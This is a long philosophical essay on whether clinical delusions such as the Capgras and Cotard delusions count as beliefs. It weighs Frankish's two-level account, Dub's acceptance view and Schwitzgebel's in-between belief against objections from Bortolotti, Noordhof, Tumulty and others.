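Frankish thinks that the everyday word "belief" covers two kinds of state. A level 1 belief is a set of dispositions to behave as would be rational if the proposition were true, given the person's other beliefs and desires. A woman who always steps over the third stair has a level 1 belief that it is loose. We ascribe such beliefs to dogs, and even to machines, based on their behaviour. A level 2 belief is a commitment to a policy of using a proposition as a premise in conscious reasoning. The woman forms one if she thinks about the stair, decides that it is dangerous, and from then on uses that as a premise, for instance when deciding whether to let a room to an elderly lodger.

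Frankish draws four contrasts between the levels. Level 1 beliefs are not conscious, and the woman may never have noticed that she avoids the stair, while level 2 beliefs are available to consciousness. She acquires level 1 beliefs passively but forms level 2 beliefs actively, by making up her mind. Level 1 belief comes in degrees, so she can have any credence (degree of confidence) from 0 to 1 that the stair is loose, but she either has or has not adopted the premise that it is. Noordhof notes that in this framework even a credence of 1 does not by itself amount to a flat-out belief. Finally, level 1 beliefs are holistic. No single one goes with any particular behaviour, because what the woman does on the stairs depends on everything else she thinks and wants. Level 2 beliefs are discrete, so she can use one on its own in an argument, or forget to use it.

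A policy has no effect unless the person is motivated to carry it out, and Frankish thinks this motivation comes from level 1. People adopt a policy because they believe, usually unconsciously, that it will be useful, and they act on it because they have a level 1 desire to carry out their policies. Beliefs at the two levels can therefore conflict. A man may argue sincerely for equality and still treat people in a prejudiced way, because he has an egalitarian belief at level 2 and a contrary one at level 1. If he keeps reasoning from the egalitarian premise, his habits may gradually change to match it.

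This account makes it much easier to ascribe a belief to the Capgras patient. A level 1 belief is a pattern of dispositions, so a person who lacks much of the pattern has the belief only approximately. Frankish borrows Schwitzgebel's term "in-between" belief for such cases. A level 2 belief is a commitment to reason and act on a claim. Someone who says that an impostor has replaced his wife, and who means and understands it, normally shows that he has made this commitment, whether or not he had good evidence. If he ignored the claim completely, we would doubt that he was sincere or that he understood what he was saying. But people often fail to follow policies they have adopted, because they are distracted or don't want to do what the policy requires. The patient's failure to search for his wife, which was central to the argument from functional role, is therefore weak evidence that he lacks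 a level 2 belief.

### Telephoning the police but staying at home

Frankish gives two reasons why an acceptance may affect behaviour only now and then. First, acting on it takes attention. A man who accepts that his wife has been replaced by an impostor still sits down to dinner and goes to bed out of habit, and at level 1 he may still believe that the woman beside him is his wife. Second, he may notice what his policy requires but want something else more. Frankish compares the effort of keeping to the policy with that of keeping to a moral principle.

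Competing desires could produce a mixed pattern of behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Capgras patient's desire to carry out his policy has a strength of 10. From the premise that his wife has gone and an impostor is in the house, he concludes that he should telephone the police and move out. Telephoning would be embarrassing, and his desire to avoid that has a strength of 4. Moving out would mean losing his home and perhaps the rest of his family, and his desire to avoid that has a strength of 60. So he makes the call but stays in the house. If the police laugh at him and his desire to avoid embarrassment rises to 12, he will not call again, although he is as committed to the premise as before.

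Defenders of the doxastic view can also say that the man stays because he is reluctant to move out. But on their view he has an ordinary belief that his wife is missing, so his wish to get her back should also count. In a loving husband that wish might have a strength of 500, and a reluctance of 60 would not keep him at home. On Frankish's account he may still believe at level 1 that his wife is at home, in which case his love for her doesn't move him as strongly to search. The conclusion of his conscious reasoning has only the 10 behind it. This seems to me the best feature of the account, since it explains how a fairly ordinary reluctance could prevent a man from doing something that ought to matter enormously to him.

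Frankish's account works less well for actions with almost no drawbacks. The man who shares his meals with the double doesn't ask her where his wife is or even silently wonder about it, though asking might have only a small drawback and wondering an even smaller one. Frankish could say that thinking about it would upset him. That may be true, but Noordhof says the same to defend the view that the man has an ordinary belief. Fred, who urged his wife to come with him to report her missing, fits Frankish's account better. Noordhof adds that Fred questioned the "double" about their past and once left the house to look for his real wife. He acted on his delusion in several of the ways that had smaller drawbacks, and otherwise lived contentedly with the "double".

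In *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, Dutta (2025) describes a patient who is harder to fit into the model. The patient claimed that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him, and then went out to buy an ice cream from a kiosk. He can hardly have done this out of habit if he had the agents in mind, so his desire to act on his policy must have been weaker than his desire for ice cream. The model allows this, because we can choose its numbers to suit any patient. It would be better supported if someone could measure how much patients want to act on their delusions without inferring it from what they do.

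### A badly formed belief, or a commitment made for other reasons

One of Frankish's two proposals about delusions is that they are level 2 beliefs. On this view, the patient was trying to find the truth when he made up his mind about the impostor, even if he did it badly. This is a doxastic view, and Frankish points out that it is easier to defend than the usual one, because the objection that patients are too irrational to count as believers applies mainly to level 1.

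The other proposal is that delusions are non-doxastic acceptances. On this view the patient has a practical reason to treat the claim as true, whether or not it is, perhaps because doing so meets some emotional need. Frankish says such a state may have exactly the same effects as an irrational level 2 belief. Both can survive any amount of contrary evidence, and both can affect reasoning and action in a patchy way. They differ only in why the person made the commitment and keeps it up. Frankish thinks these motives are usually unconscious, so asking the patient will not settle which state he is in.

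He compares delusion with religious faith. Some religious people talk as if keeping their faith against the evidence were a virtue, or even a duty, which suggests that they don't hold it to the standards they apply to ordinary beliefs. A delusion might be a kind of pathological faith, although religious faith has the support of a culture and usually does no harm.

Frankish does not insist on the non-doxastic proposal. He allows that some delusions may be doxastic and others non-doxastic, and that many acceptances have mixed motives, so there may be no answer to whether they are beliefs. In a reply to readers of his post, Frankish (2014) says that whatever is belief-like in a delusion is an acceptance. He calls this "a fairly weak claim", because he thinks all conscious belief is acceptance of some sort. The claim excludes only delusions that are wholly passive and unconscious. He also assumes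 that patients have some underlying disturbance of perception or feeling, which causes distress but has no delusional content until the patient accepts an interpretation of it. His position is more cautious than Egan's proposal, which introduces an attitude that nobody had described before.

Dutta questions whether motive separates belief from non-doxastic acceptance. In an example Dutta takes from the philosopher Susanna Rinard, a man with a mysterious illness has a 25 per cent chance of surviving, or 45 per cent if he believes that he will survive. Rinard holds that he should believe it. Dutta needs only the weaker claim that people can and do form beliefs for reasons like this. If they do, a state can have a practical motive and still be a belief. Dutta therefore classes delusions as explicit beliefs, which patients endorse and defend in argument, and says that a contrary implicit belief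 often guides their unreflective actions. This is close to Frankish's two levels, but Dutta counts a delusion as a belief even when its motive is emotional.

Frankish could reply that the sick man can only accept that he will survive, and that he will benefit only if real belief follows. That may well be right, but then the belief he needs must differ from the acceptance he can adopt at once in something other than motive. Yet a non-doxastic acceptance was supposed to differ from a level 2 belief only in its motive.

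### Bortolotti's objections

Lisa Bortolotti discussed the two levels in her book on delusions but decided against using them for three reasons, each of which Frankish has answered. One was that she thought the levels were idealised, since she saw no reason why an unconscious belief must also be passive, graded and holistic. Frankish agrees that these features need not go together. He claims that there are two kinds of state, dispositions and policies, and that each happens to have its own set of features.

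She also objected that conscious beliefs come in degrees. Frankish replies that a person either has or hasn't adopted a premise, but can be more or less strongly committed to one they have adopted, just as some members of a club are keener than others.

Her third objection was that, on Frankish's view, level 2 beliefs would have no effect on behaviour. Frankish agrees that this would be implausible but denies that his view implies it. He holds that level 2 beliefs directly influence whatever people do as a result of conscious reasoning, including telephoning the police as well as talking, and says only that this influence can fail.

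Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, is not persuaded. She points out that people can introspect some of their behavioural dispositions and may accept some things without deliberating. Frankish himself says that policies can become habits. If the boundary between dispositions and acceptances is this fluid, she sees little point in sorting beliefs into types. Saying that many delusions are more like acceptances than dispositions might describe them better, but she thinks it would explain little more and would not settle whether they are beliefs.

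Bortolotti prefers to explain a patient's inaction by other features of the illness. A hospital patient may say that the nurses are poisoning her and still eat the food they serve. Depression, flattened emotion and loss of motivation are common in the disorders that produce delusions, and any of them might stop her from acting on what she believes, as might conflicting attitudes or her surroundings. Dutta objects that this explains why patients fail to act on a delusion but not why they do things that conflict with it. Bleuler described asylum patients who called themselves the emperor and the pope but helped to manure the fields, and apathy wouldn't explain why they did that work. Bortolotti's appeal to surroundings is more useful here than Dutta allows, since the patients lived in an institution where other people presumably decided how they spent the day.

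I don't think Bortolotti is right that the two levels explain nothing. If delusions are level 2 states, they should affect what patients do deliberately, and affect their quick reactions much less, whereas an ordinary belief should affect both. But some patients show the opposite pattern. Noordhof describes a man who took his wife for a former colleague he disliked. He was prepared to leave hospital and let her look after him, a decision people usually think about. But when she tried to kiss him, he became angry and brandished his walking stick, and he later told his doctor that his wife would not have liked another woman kissing him. The delusion showed in his immediate reaction but not in his considered decision. Frankish could say that the delusion had by then spread to level 1, and that the man's need for care outweighed his policy when he agreed to go home. That is possible, but if we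 can move a delusion between levels to suit each piece of behaviour, the framework no longer predicts much, which is roughly Bortolotti's worry.

### Why would anyone accept that they are dead?

The lawyer has a practical reason to accept that her client is innocent. If delusions are non-doxastic acceptances, patients must have practical reasons too, and for some delusions one is easy to find. After a stroke, some people deny that their left side is paralysed. They want nothing to be wrong with them, and Noordhof agrees that the non-doxastic version might work here. But he asks why anybody would adopt a policy of accepting that they are dead, or that an impostor has replaced someone they love. The natural answer is that they think it is true, which means they believe it.

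Frankish replies that accepting something is different from welcoming it, and that patients may find a conclusion distressing "but feel they have to acknowledge it all the same". Many people who receive bad news do feel this way, but someone who feels that she has to acknowledge a conclusion is responding to what seems to her to be the truth. By Frankish's own test, she has a level 2 belief. Frankish therefore defends the claim that delusions are acceptances by giving up the claim that they are non-doxastic ones.

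He also suggests that a bizarre explanation might comfort the patient by giving her a simple framework for what is happening to her. Dutta has a similar idea about a young man in the early stages of schizophrenia who already feels afraid and cut off from other people. If the FBI were following him, those feelings would make sense, so the frightening thought relieves some of the tension. This answer is better because it shows how an unpleasant idea could still meet a need. But an explanation relieves confusion only if the person takes it to be correct. A woman whose body feels unreal will be no less confused if she treats "I am dead" as a useful premise and has no view about whether it is true.

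There is also some evidence that patients care whether their delusions are true. LU, the woman who insisted in tears that she had died, slowly gave up the idea after someone pointed out that the other dead people she had come across, unlike her, did not move or talk. Another patient, MF, stopped taking his wife for an impostor when someone showed him that her ring, which he had bought, was engraved with his initials. Noordhof reports both cases in defence of the doxastic view, but they bear even more directly on motive. If LU had accepted that she was dead because it comforted her, regardless of the facts, an argument about how dead people behave should not have mattered to her. Most delusions are much harder to shift, though, and patients who resist every argument may have different motives from hers.

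Noordhof also objects to how the non-doxastic version explains patients who do act. On that version, a man who telephones the police about his missing wife does so because he is unconsciously confident that reasoning from the premise that she is missing will lead him to do something desirable, not because he takes her to be missing. Noordhof doubts that this makes the call any easier to understand than a belief that she was missing would. In the invented example above, I gave the man's desire to carry out his policy a strength of 10 without saying where it came from. If he thinks the premise is true, that explains why he wants to act on it; otherwise, Frankish has to find some other need that the call serves, and nobody has found a convincing one for Capgras.

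### Dub on feelings in place of motives

Richard Dub agrees that delusions are acceptances but thinks Frankish is wrong to look for a motive. In a comment on Frankish's post, he distinguishes adopting a policy from having one. Adopting a policy is an action, which people do for reasons, but having one is a state that a person might get into in other ways. Dub imagines waking up with a policy of reasoning from some premise because of a knock on the head during the night. Without having chosen the policy, he would be disposed to think and act exactly like someone who had. If delusions start like this, we need not ask what a person gains by accepting that she is dead.

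In *Delusions as Acceptances*, Dub (2014) describes the resulting state as something like a supposition that the person doesn't recognise as one. Dinner guests can suppose something for the sake of argument and talk for an hour as if they believed it, but they normally know that they are only supposing. Dub thinks that if they lost track of this, they would look very much like people with delusions, except that people don't usually form delusions voluntarily. His dissertation mentions that patients can occasionally tell their delusions apart from their ordinary beliefs, and sometimes speak of their "delusional reality". This is easier to understand if delusions and beliefs are different kinds of state.

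According to Dub, the acceptance comes from a cognitive feeling, such as the feeling that one knows a name or the Capgras patient's feeling that his wife is unfamiliar. *Delusion and Emotion* (Dub, 2014) compares such feelings with emotions. Fear makes people want to run away. A feeling of unfamiliarity has no such obvious effect on the body, but it may produce tendencies to attend to certain things and to reason in certain ways, and Dub thinks these include a tendency to form acceptances. He suspects that phobias work similarly, giving the person a brief conviction much like a delusion.

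Noordhof takes the rest of the theory from a later paper of Dub's, which proposes that patients go on accepting the claim because they experience these feelings as a kind of internal evidence. On this account, the feelings exist because a temporary simulated belief is sometimes useful. When something alarming happens, we need to reason and act on it quickly, without first bringing all our other beliefs into line. This would explain why delusions stay so isolated. It would also fit the patient who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but not when they telephoned, since the feeling presumably depended on seeing their faces.

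Dub's theory handles distressing delusions much better than Frankish's non-doxastic proposal. A woman with the Cotard delusion may be severely depressed and find that her body and the food she eats feel unreal. If feelings like these can produce an acceptance directly, she can accept something she hates. But Frankish distinguishes non-doxastic acceptances from beliefs by their motives, and Dub can't do this for a state that arises without a motive. He has to rely instead on the idea that simulated beliefs work differently from real ones.

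Noordhof doubts that they do. He thinks people may form real beliefs quickly, because they trust their senses, other people and their own feelings unless they have a reason not to. On his view, they may then check those beliefs and fit them in with the rest more slowly. If so, a quick response to an alarm doesn't require a separate kind of state. He also points out that patients often elaborate on their delusions over time, which is surprising if the state is meant to avoid wider changes in what they think. One might add that a delusion can last for years, whereas a simulated belief was supposed to be temporary. Dub could say that the feeling comes back every time the patient sees his wife and renews the acceptance. That is plausible for a husband at home, but less so for one who has spent a month in hospital without seeing her and still tells the doctors that she is an impostor.

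The comparison with phobias raises a different problem. A person who is terrified of spiders will go to great lengths to avoid them. If feelings can produce acceptances that control behaviour this strongly, we can no longer argue that a delusion must be an acceptance because the patient hardly acts on it.

Noordhof's most serious criticism is that a feeling of unfamiliarity would explain why a man tells everyone that his wife seems strange to him, but not why he says that she is an impostor. Noordhof thinks he says this because the feeling leads him to take it to be true, and a man who takes this to be true seems to believe it. Dub can answer that strong feelings often lead people to accept more than the feelings support, as when someone who is afraid of a dog accepts that it is dangerous. But most of us would say that the frightened person believes the dog is dangerous, at least until the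 owner calls it off.

Dub also holds that a patient who comes to believe the content of his delusion is no longer deluded. Noordhof finds this hard to accept, since we would normally say that such a person had sunk deeper into the delusion. He suggests applying Dub's idea only to patients who sense that the delusion conflicts with what they see and hear and with what other people tell them, and so don't take it to be true, but whose feeling about the thought is so strong that they cannot let it go. Such a patient might well have an acceptance without a belief. We would expect him to hesitate when asked whether he really believed what he was saying, unlike the patient who exclaimed that of course he did.

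## What is in-between belief, and how does it differ from being unsure?

Egan and Frankish each say what kind of state a delusion is. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that for some patients there is no such answer. These patients resemble believers in some ways but not in others, and once we have described how, there is nothing more to discover about whether they really believe the delusion.

### Believing as matching a profile

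In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) compares having a belief to having a personality trait. A hot-tempered man tends to get angry at small provocations, stay angry after a quarrel, and feel frustrated as soon as he doesn't get his way. Being hot-tempered is just having enough of these tendencies, with nothing further behind them.

On this account, beliefs work in the same way. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. He will say so if someone asks, and he will go to the fridge when he wants a beer (behavioural dispositions). He would feel surprised to find the fridge empty (a phenomenal disposition, which concerns conscious experience). He is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house (a cognitive disposition). Tendencies like these make up the dispositional profile of this belief, and Joe has the belief because he matches the profile closely enough.

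No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief, though some matter more than others. Even a feeling of inner assent is not enough, since people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand. How close a match we need depends on why we are asking. For example, a schoolgirl has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether they were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Without any change in her state of mind, we can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to predict how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we shouldn't say so if we want to describe what she understands about American history.

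Schwitzgebel allows for excusing conditions. If Joe is stingy, he may keep quiet about the beer when a thirsty guest arrives, and this doesn't count at all against his believing it is there. But excuses must have limits, or we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates good excuses from bad ones, though a good one usually covers only a narrow range of circumstances. When the guest leaves, for example, Joe behaves like a believer again. If he denied having beer when he understood the question and had no wish to lie, we would expect him to depart from the profile in many other ways too.

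The account's most distinctive consequence appears in cases like Geraldine's. Her teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but in a certain mood she would admit it to her therapist, and she is afraid and suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that when we know how Geraldine is disposed to act, think and feel, we know everything relevant to what she believes, even while she is working for a client and not thinking about her son: "There are no further facts to report." Someone who pictures beliefs as sentences stored in the head will suppose instead that the relevant sentence is either there or not.

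### From Daiyu to an ordinary believer

Schwitzgebel's *Mad Belief?* (2011) applies this account to delusions. The title alludes to David Lewis's imaginary madman, whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. Lewis held that this could still be pain. Schwitzgebel asks whether a belief could be equally detached from its normal causes and effects.

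He invents a woman called Daiyu, who supposedly believes most pearls are white. She acquired this belief by watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds, and she might lose it by putting daisies in her hair. If you ask her, she says most pearls are black. She wouldn't suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery. Her "belief" makes the left side of her body flush when she is on the telephone, and makes her say "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty.

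Schwitzgebel expects us to agree that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white. If she doesn't, a state must play the role of a belief in the person who has it. It isn't enough for states of the same type to play that role in most people, which is how Lewis thought of pain. So we can't call the Capgras patient a believer on the grounds that his state would work as a belief in a healthier mind. Schwitzgebel counts only a state's effects and allows that a belief can arise in any odd way, so he has no reason to deny that a delusion is a belief just because its origin is strange.

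We can imagine a row of a hundred people, from an ordinary believer at one end to Daiyu at the other, in which each person differs very slightly from the next. One person would recommend pearls to the friend, and her neighbour, otherwise just like her, would not. It is hard to accept that such a small difference could separate a believer from a non-believer anywhere in the row. If no sharp line exists, "believes that most pearls are white" is a vague expression, like "tall", and some people near the middle will be in-between cases.

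Schwitzgebel admits that this doesn't show that any real patient is an in-between case. "Tall" is vague too, but a man of seven feet is simply tall. Most patients with delusions sincerely assert them, and one might hold that sincere assertion is enough for belief, whatever else is missing. Schwitzgebel argues against this view with a case unrelated to delusion.

### Juliet

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She defends this view sincerely and passionately. But on the first day of term, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does, and her marking shows the same bias. When she helps hire an office manager, she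 needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is capable. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

Does Juliet believe that the races are equally intelligent? "Yes" is good enough if we want to know which side she will take in a debate. "No" is fairer if one black student is advising another on whether to take her class. Someone who wants to describe her accurately for all purposes should give neither answer, and instead say how she thinks, speaks and reacts in different situations.

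Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, by contrast, hold that Juliet believes what she professes. Gendler calls habitual, automatic responses such as Juliet's biased ones "aliefs", and argues that beliefs, unlike aliefs, respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. When he starts to park in a different place, he soon walks there after work out of habit. People's professed opinions, on the other hand, often survive a great deal of contrary evidence. He also points out that Juliet's bias includes judgments about how clever particular people are, not just feelings and habits.

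By Gendler's test, the Capgras patient who lives contentedly with his wife would, surprisingly, believe that she is his wife, and his talk of an impostor would be the alief. His conduct fits the evidence that she is his wife, while what he says resists correction. Juliet's professed opinion rests on evidence and her reactions lag behind it, so the test counts that opinion as her belief. Even those who think that Juliet believes what she says have therefore not given us a reason to take the patient at his word.

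David Hunter takes the opposite view of cases like Juliet's. He thinks her everyday reactions show what she believes, and she has merely disowned the belief. Schwitzgebel finds this attractive but thinks it leaves out the side she would take in an argument and her own best assessment of the evidence. Brie Gertler seems to think that such a person holds both beliefs. Schwitzgebel finds this confusing without an explanation of how Juliet is egalitarian and how she isn't, and once that is given, he can't see what ascribing contradictory beliefs adds. Frankish could give her one belief at each of his two levels, but her egalitarianism is not confined to conscious reasoning, since she also recoils immediately from blatant racism.

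Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for his answer. If professing equality were enough to count as believing in it, people could too easily think themselves free of prejudice. This is a good reason to be strict about Juliet but a weak one for being strict about delusions, since nobody becomes complacent by calling the Capgras patient a believer. With delusions, the practical risk is that a doctor or relative who hears "he believes it" will expect the patient to act in ways he never does.

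### A label, not a third state

As Maura Tumulty (2011) explains in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, a person has an in-between belief when they don't fully fit the profile for believing something, or the profile for any neighbouring attitude, such as imagining it or believing the opposite. The term describes this imperfect fit rather than naming a new attitude comparable to Egan's bimagination. Similarly, someone who is singing "Tea for Two" badly need not be singing some other song well.

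Schwitzgebel compares in-between belief to a computer that rarely crashes except just after a print job. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on an aeroplane, that the computer is stable, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. People would ask when and why it crashes, and nobody would conclude that it is in a third condition, distinct from stability and instability, that engineers ought to investigate.

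Bortolotti complains that this leaves it unclear what a delusion is, and she considers two interpretations. A delusion might be a belief whose content is indeterminate, or a hybrid, partly a belief and partly something else. Egan, not Schwitzgebel, proposes the hybrid. Tumulty thinks that the content can be as unsettled as the attitude. A woman may be disposed to say that an impostor has replaced her husband, but grasp this thought too loosely for us to ask what attitude she takes to it. Tumulty doesn't infer that the woman has a belief with indeterminate content, since the woman may have only a set of dispositions, some of which we can't describe without mentioning impostors.

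### Three people who score 0.6

"Partial belief" can mean a middling credence, a partial match to a believer's profile, or a conviction that comes and goes. Some invented numbers will help distinguish these meanings.

A juror has a credence of 0.6 that the defendant is guilty. She says he probably did it but she isn't sure. She would pay up to 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if he is guilty. She votes to acquit because she has a reasonable doubt, and she would be only mildly surprised to learn that he was innocent. She has all the characteristic dispositions of a person who is unsure in this way.

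Suppose a Capgras patient has six of ten dispositions characteristic of a man who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. He says that she is an impostor, thinks it when he looks at her, rejects denials, gives reasons, feels uneasy when she uses his wife's name, and won't sign a form naming her as his wife. But he doesn't worry about his wife, search for her, wonder how the double knows so much, or keep his distance from the double. He never says "probably", and he would bet his house that he is right.

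Although six out of ten is 0.6, this patient is not 60 per cent confident. If he were, he would hedge when he spoke, and he would surely make some enquiries, since a 60 per cent chance that his wife is missing would alarm a loving husband. Low confidence would not explain why he speaks with certainty or why he stays calm.

In-between belief and being unsure also differ in how they change. Suppose the juror hears testimony that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Her odds rise from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, so her credence rises to about 0.82. She will now speak more firmly, pay up to 82 pence for the ticket and feel more inclined to convict. Her dispositions move together because they all reflect one degree of confidence. The patient's dispositions needn't move together. An argument might stop him from giving reasons for his claim but leave him just as ready to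 assert it and no more inclined to look for his wife.

A count of dispositions also doesn't show which ones a person has, and there are 210 ways to have exactly six out of ten. A man might worry, search, wonder, keep his distance, feel uneasy and refuse to sign the form, but never admit, even to himself, that he suspects an impostor. He would also score six, but he and the patient would have only two of the ten dispositions in common. This is why Schwitzgebel says that a single number is often inadequate. He also would not simply count dispositions, because some are more central to a belief than others.

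Schwitzgebel complicates the contrast by listing low confidence among the ways of departing from a believer's profile. The juror only partly matches the profile for believing that the defendant is guilty, so she could count as an in-between case too. But she completely fits another familiar profile, so a single degree of confidence can describe her state, which is not true of the patient.

The third person is wholly convinced on six days out of ten that an impostor has replaced her husband, and laughs at the idea on the other four. Her average degree of belief is again 0.6, yet on any given day the question of whether she believes it has a plain yes or no answer. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in-between believing is a degree of belief that changes sharply with context, as hers does. This fits the patient who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but not when they telephoned. It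 fits Juliet less well, because while marking a black student's essay on racial equality she can agree with its conclusion and undervalue the essay at the same moment. It also leaves open what she believes about race when she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about it.

Wavering and partial match can occur together. Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next two mornings, he drives towards the bridge anyway. As he reads the email, all his dispositions may briefly be those of a believer, but they then fall back into a mixture. Schwitzgebel adds that Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed, so Schwitzgebel has to reject the common view that people determinately believe whatever they know. That is a considerable drawback, though it does sound natural for Ben's wife to say, "You know the bridge is closed."

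There is some evidence that patients who are more confident in a delusion are not more likely to act on it. *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, where Tumulty develops her view at greater length, cites 1993 work by Alec Buchanan and colleagues, which found that patients were more likely to act on a delusion when they held it with less conviction. If patients failed to act because they were unsure, those with less conviction should have been less likely to act. Buchanan and Wessely later suggested that some patients act to test the delusion, which would mean they doubt it and want to find out whether it is true.

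### Masked and missing dispositions

To decide how far a patient matches the profile, we have to know which dispositions he has, and he may have some that he never shows. In Tumulty's example, you are planning a surprise party for a friend. You would normally tell anyone who asked that the plans are going well, but you say nothing while your friend is in the room. Your friend's presence masks a disposition that you still have. By contrast, a man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may have kept silent for so long that he has lost the disposition to say what he thinks. The vow explains his silence, but it doesn't show that he still has the disposition.

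Tumulty reserves the word "excuse" for something that masks a disposition the person still has. An excuse doesn't weaken a person's match to the profile for a belief, but a missing disposition does, even when there is a good explanation for its absence. She argues that Bayne and Pacherie, who use Schwitzgebel's account to defend the doxastic view that delusions are beliefs, don't distinguish masked dispositions from missing ones.

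Fear of hospital, which Bayne and Pacherie mention, works as an excuse only if the husband also believes something further, such as that he couldn't look for his wife from a locked ward. As Tumulty notices, a loving husband would normally accept a stay in hospital if it might save her.

Loss of motivation is harder to assess. It might leave a person's other dispositions intact, so that he would act as a believer does once his motivation returned. But Tumulty cites research on schizophrenia in which people fail to pursue a benefit because they have trouble seeing it as important or keeping it in mind. A man with this difficulty may not search for his wife because he can't hold on to the thought that she is in danger. His inaction is then a symptom of lacking some of a believer's cognitive and emotional dispositions.

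One way to check whether patients have a believer's cognitive dispositions is to challenge their delusions. In research by Buchanan and colleagues, an interviewer presented 79 patients with something that seemed to contradict their delusion. Of the 23 who sometimes acted on their delusions, 9 ignored the challenge and 12 became less sure or otherwise changed their conviction. Of the 56 who didn't act on them, 45 ignored it and 8 changed their conviction. Tumulty would expect believers to explain the contradiction away in a way that fit the delusion, but only one of the 79 patients did. Tumulty concludes that many patients lack dispositions that distinguish believing from imagining.

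The figures support her less than she suggests, because a believer can also respond to counter-evidence by becoming less confident, as 20 of these patients seem to have done. And a patient who has heard the same objection from every doctor may ignore it out of weariness. But about half of those who acted on their delusions changed their conviction when challenged, compared with one in seven of those who didn't act on them. So the patients who behaved more like believers also responded to evidence more like believers. Schwitzgebel's account would lead us to expect this, since he thinks belief is a useful notion because its dispositions tend to occur together.

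Tumulty allows that saying a patient believes his delusion can be convenient, as long as the listener won't expect too much. She denies that this convenience helps the doxastic view against Currie. The same standard would favour saying "he imagines it" in a conversation where that would mislead people less.

Tumulty thinks that ascribing a belief to someone can carry more weight when the person is able to live up to it. People hold one another to what they profess. If a friend says that her family matters more than her career, and we remind her of this when she works late again, she may start coming home earlier, so describing her that way can help make the description true. Tumulty doubts that many patients with delusions respond to this kind of prompting. Those who do, perhaps with the help of cognitive behavioural therapy, may come to match the belief's profile better, or may see how badly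 they match it and give up the delusion.

### Responsibility and the need for an answer

Bortolotti originally objected to a sliding scale of belief on practical grounds. Whether someone did something intentionally depends partly on what they believed, so if there is no definite answer about what they believed, there may be none about whether they acted intentionally. Schwitzgebel replies that in many cases of delusion it should be difficult to say whether an action was intentional, and that a theory which makes it easy is too simple.

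Bortolotti answers that the question can matter a lot, because lawyers, policymakers and ordinary people connect having beliefs with autonomy and moral responsibility. A patient's treatment and rights may depend on whether others think he believes what he says. We could stop making this connection, or we could say that someone with partial beliefs is partly autonomous. But she thinks that if the connection is justified, a minimal, all-or-nothing notion of belief would be easier to apply.

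She is right that courts and hospitals have to reach decisions, but they can do so by setting a threshold on a continuous scale, as the law does with drivers' blood alcohol. They also often need to answer a narrower question than whether the patient believes his delusion. If a man leaves nothing in his will to "the double", a judge has to find out whether the delusion influenced the will. How politely he treats her at dinner matters much less. Porcher would talk of belief only in therapeutic and legal settings that can't do without it, and would otherwise describe the processes that produce delusions.

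Bortolotti finds it plausible that beliefs must have belief-like effects, accepts that delusions which patients barely endorse are borderline cases, and suggests that "in-between" may suit some people with advanced dementia. But she insists that most patients endorse their delusions firmly enough to count as believers. For her, the woman who says that the nurses are poisoning her but eats their food has a belief that doesn't affect her actions as it should. Schwitzgebel would not simply say that she believes it. The two could agree on everything this woman is disposed to do and feel. In that case, on Schwitzgebel's own view, they disagree only about which description is more useful.

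A related worry is that few attitudes would count as beliefs under a strict standard. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* counts Schwitzgebel among the revisionists, who reserve the word "belief" for attitudes that play the full role, and objects that this preserves an idealised notion of belief. Schwitzgebel can point to the many ordinary cases in which people's dispositions promptly match what they have learned. When someone tells him that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, he immediately starts to take his questions and forms to John. But he accepts that values and deep commitments are often different. He says that he values his family over his work, notices that he goes to work early and comes home late, and concludes that he only "kind of" believes it. Anyone who finds that answer natural will accept that somewhat fewer attitudes count as beliefs.

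### What does a partial match explain?

Tim Bayne and Anandi Hattiangadi raise a problem about explaining action. We normally say that Joe went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it. If believing this consists partly in being disposed to go to the fridge, the explanation can seem empty, like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it tends to make people sleepy. The problem looks even worse for in-between cases. If it isn't quite true that a man believes his wife is missing, it is hard to see how his belief can explain why he telephoned the police.

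Dispositionalists can reply that Joe's belief explains his trip to the fridge by placing it in a wider pattern. We learn that he would also have offered a guest a beer and been surprised by an empty shelf, and that he didn't go there for milk, even though we don't learn the mechanism. For the man who telephones the police, we have to cite a narrower disposition, such as treating the claim as true when he is talking to officials. We learn less from this than we would from "he believed it", but that would also lead us to expect a search that never takes place.

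A limitation of this reply is that we cannot learn from the patient's profile what in him leads him to make the telephone call but not to search. Schwitzgebel accepts this. He offers his account as a complement to theories of mental representation, and leaves the reasons for a match or mismatch to further research. If Egan were right about bimagination, he would have told us something about those reasons.

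Noordhof makes a similar complaint about half-belief. He grants that it may be a fair summary of a person's dispositions, but asks how we would expect a half-believer to behave, and how this would differ from the behaviour of someone who bimagines the same thing. He discusses a later version of Juliet, who says that people of all races are equally beautiful but responds more strongly to beauty in white people. If she says this only to win her liberal friends' approval, she secretly believes that white people are more beautiful. If she would say it anyway, she may believe in equal beauty and simply be more moved by white faces. Noordhof thinks either description explains more than saying that she half-believes it.

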